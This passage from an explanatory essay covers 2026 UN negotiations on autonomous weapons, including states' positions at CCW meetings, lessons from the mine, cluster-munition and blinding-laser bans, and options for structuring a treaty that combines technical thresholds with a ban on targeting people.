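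The United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, an automatic transcript of a preparatory meeting held a week after the agreement, records several governments' dissatisfaction with the final version. Brazil regretted several of the technical cuts and thought the text failed to recognise an existing ban on weapons whose effects nobody can anticipate or limit. Panama and Cuba also regretted the loss of ethical considerations. Austria complained that a few delegations had introduced fundamental changes at the last minute.

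More technical provisions than moral ones disappeared, but the drafts contained more of them. The technical provisions could all have restricted what armies do. Some objections also concerned legal form. In the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), a transcript of the session on 3 September, the group's chair explains that some delegations rejected the word "shall" in former paragraph 34 because it sounded like a treaty. That paragraph appears to have been the one on manufacture and transfer. The chair thought "should" might weaken obligations states already have, so he deleted the paragraph.

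The group's definition is fairly broad. According to the United Nations transcript of the last day, the chair explained that it depends on what a system can do, not on its designer's purpose. The munition over the village road still meets the definition, but one that attacks a particular formation the commander has already identified might not. A definition based on capability should make inspection somewhat easier, since inspectors can examine what software can do but not what its designer intended.

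### Why governments disagree about a treaty

In October 2026, 163 states backed a non-binding resolution calling for negotiations on an instrument in the UN General Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament. The CCW's Review Conference then met in Geneva from 16 to 20 November. Seven states, including Brazil, Austria and New Zealand, proposed negotiations on a binding agreement, according to NetNewsLedger's *UN-backed talks extend autonomous weapons discussions without binding rules* (2026). Some delegations would not accept the word "negotiate", so the conference settled on "develop", as Yeni Safak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* reports.

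The experts will work on the instrument in 2027 and 2028 and are due to recommend in 2028 whether it should be binding (Anews). As of December 2026, then, no treaty specifically bans or restricts autonomous weapons.

Russia told the September preparatory meeting that it saw no convincing argument for new restrictions or prohibitions. It said existing law already covers the weapons, the weapons could reduce harm, and each state should choose its own methods of human control. Russia may be right that accurate weapons would reduce harm, but this is a weak reason to reject a rule like Clause A, which would permit them. Its objection to outsiders deciding how a state controls its weapons is a better reason, though many people will not find it appealing.

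At the same meeting, the United States asked for more time for experts to work out in more detail how existing law applies, and for governments to exchange information about their practice voluntarily. It had earlier argued that new bans could hold back precise weapons. In 2021 it proposed a non-binding code of conduct, which received little support, according to Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots: Military Powers Stymie Ban* (2021). Human Rights Watch held Russia, the United States, India and Israel mainly responsible for blocking negotiations that year. Israel has argued in CCW meetings that existing humanitarian law is sufficient, that a ban would be premature, and that autonomous weapons could help armies comply with the law by striking more precisely.

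India does not want rules to stigmatise new technology, and points out that states face different threats. Türkiye accepted the September text only on the understanding that it created no new legal duties and was not a step towards a treaty. Singapore would welcome binding rules in principle, but argued that a treaty without the states that build the weapons would hardly be effective.

Supporters of a treaty mostly give practical reasons too. Austria fears that countries will interpret the law differently, and New Zealand wants common standards that last. Before the November conference, Amnesty International, Human Rights Watch and Stop Killer Robots called for a one-year mandate to negotiate a treaty, so that governments could set limits before armies came to depend on the weapons (Human Rights Watch (2026)). This argument supports early action on either ground, because an army that has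 already bought 10,000 munitions will resist a strict pass mark almost as strongly as a ban.

### Mines, cluster munitions and lasers

Campaigners often cite earlier weapons bans as evidence that a treaty is possible. The three most relevant bans differ in how much harm the weapons had done beforehand and in which states joined.

| Ban | Harm before the ban | Exception for better versions | United States, Russia and China |
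|---|---|---|---|
| Blinding lasers (1995) | Very little | None | All joined |
| Anti-personnel mines (1997) | About 2,000 people killed or injured a month, on an ICRC estimate from the 1990s | None | None joined |
| Cluster munitions (2008) | Many civilian deaths, often from bomblets that exploded after the fighting | A few types that seek out single targets and can both destroy and deactivate themselves | None joined |

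Governments first tried a technical rule for mines. A CCW protocol of 1996 allows armies to scatter anti-personnel mines from aircraft or artillery if at most 10% fail to destroy themselves within 30 days, and at most 1 in 1,000 still work after 120 days. Many governments and campaigners thought this rule was too weak. Canada invited like-minded states to negotiate outside the CCW, and 122 of them signed a treaty in December 1997 that bans all anti-personnel mines, including those that reliably switch themselves off.

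The case for that treaty rested largely on evidence about civilian casualties, which is a contingent ground, yet the treaty makes no exception for mines that meet a performance standard. One likely reason is that an absolute rule is much easier to check. A newly laid mine is evidence of a violation, whatever its failure rate. So people who hold only the technical ground can sometimes have good reason to support a permanent ban, if they expect armies to abuse exceptions. The same reasoning could lead them to support Clause B while rejecting the moral argument for it.

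Cluster munitions show how hard it is to rely on a performance threshold. Tests of the M85, an Israeli bomblet with a self-destruct device, had suggested that about 1% would fail to explode, but after the 2006 war in Lebanon, clearance teams found a failure rate closer to 10%. The 2008 treaty banning cluster munitions still exempts munitions with fewer than ten heavy bomblets, if each bomblet detects and attacks a single target and has both an electronic self-destruct mechanism and an electronic feature that deactivates it. The ICRC counts sensor-fused munitions, which detect and attack vehicles like this, among existing autonomous weapons. The states that banned cluster munitions therefore exempted some autonomous weapons because they expected them to endanger fewer civilians.

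The ban on blinding lasers is the best precedent for an argument that does not depend on how well a weapon performs. Few armies had such lasers in 1995, so campaigners could not point to thousands of victims. They argued that deliberately blinding a soldier for life is cruel, and a laser that blinded more reliably would only have been worse. Governments, including the major military powers, agreed to the ban by consensus within the CCW.

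But lasers were a much easier case. They had little military value that other weapons lacked, and any army that introduced them risked having its own soldiers blinded. The ban is also narrow. It covers only lasers designed to cause permanent blindness, so an army may still use a rangefinder that blinds someone by accident. The objection was to an injury that doctors could describe, so nobody had to accept a theory about who makes a decision. Autonomous weapons can kill in the same way as piloted ones, and armies in Ukraine already rely on some of them. Restricting them on grounds of human dignity means persuading governments to give up much more, for a reason that is harder to see than an injury.

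It would be rash to infer from only three cases, each involving several kinds of argument, that one kind is the most persuasive. Evidence of civilian deaths persuaded most governments to ban mines and cluster munitions, but not the largest military powers. An argument from cruelty persuaded those powers to ban blinding lasers, but they had little to lose from that ban. How much a country would lose by giving up the weapon seems to have mattered at least as much as the type of argument.

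If the CCW's consensus rule blocks a treaty, its supporters could again take negotiations elsewhere. Anews reports that Stop Killer Robots has suggested the General Assembly. This would probably produce stronger rules but bind fewer major powers. Even an absolute rule may not last. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland withdrew from the mine treaty in 2025 and early 2026 because they feared Russia, although no new evidence showed that mines had become safer for civilians. A government might likewise withdraw from a treaty with a moral clause if it thought it needed autonomous weapons to survive.

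### One rule for different reasons

Governments can support the same rule for different reasons. The ICRC's clause, for example, would forbid weapons that target people. An army lawyer may support it because no camera can reliably recognise surrender, the Holy See because it thinks only a human can make a moral judgement, and a police reformer because they fear what a government would do with such weapons at home.

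They would begin to disagree if someone proposed extending or relaxing the clause. Suppose a party wanted it to cover weapons that attack crewed vehicles. The Holy See would have a reason to agree, but the lawyer might not if software identified carriers well. If trials showed that a munition recognised surrender more reliably than infantry do, the lawyer might want an exception, which the Holy See would still oppose.

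Negotiators could postpone these disputes by leaving the reasons out of the treaty, but lawyers interpret a treaty partly by its purpose, so someone would eventually have to say what it was. Negotiators could instead list several reasons in the preamble and keep the ban in force unless the parties agree to change it. Any government that wanted an exception would then have to persuade the others first. A government that supports the ban only on technical grounds might accept this if it thought the necessary trials were decades away, but might refuse if it expected them within five years.

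The CCW experts could also put the two kinds of clause in separate articles. A threshold like Clause A could apply to attacks on vehicles and be open to amendment every few years, while a ban on targeting people stayed in force indefinitely. A state that rejected the second article could still accept the first, if the treaty allowed this. Switzerland has said it is open to a combination of binding and non-binding elements, which might let governments agree on testing by 2028 even if they still disagree about who may decide to kill.
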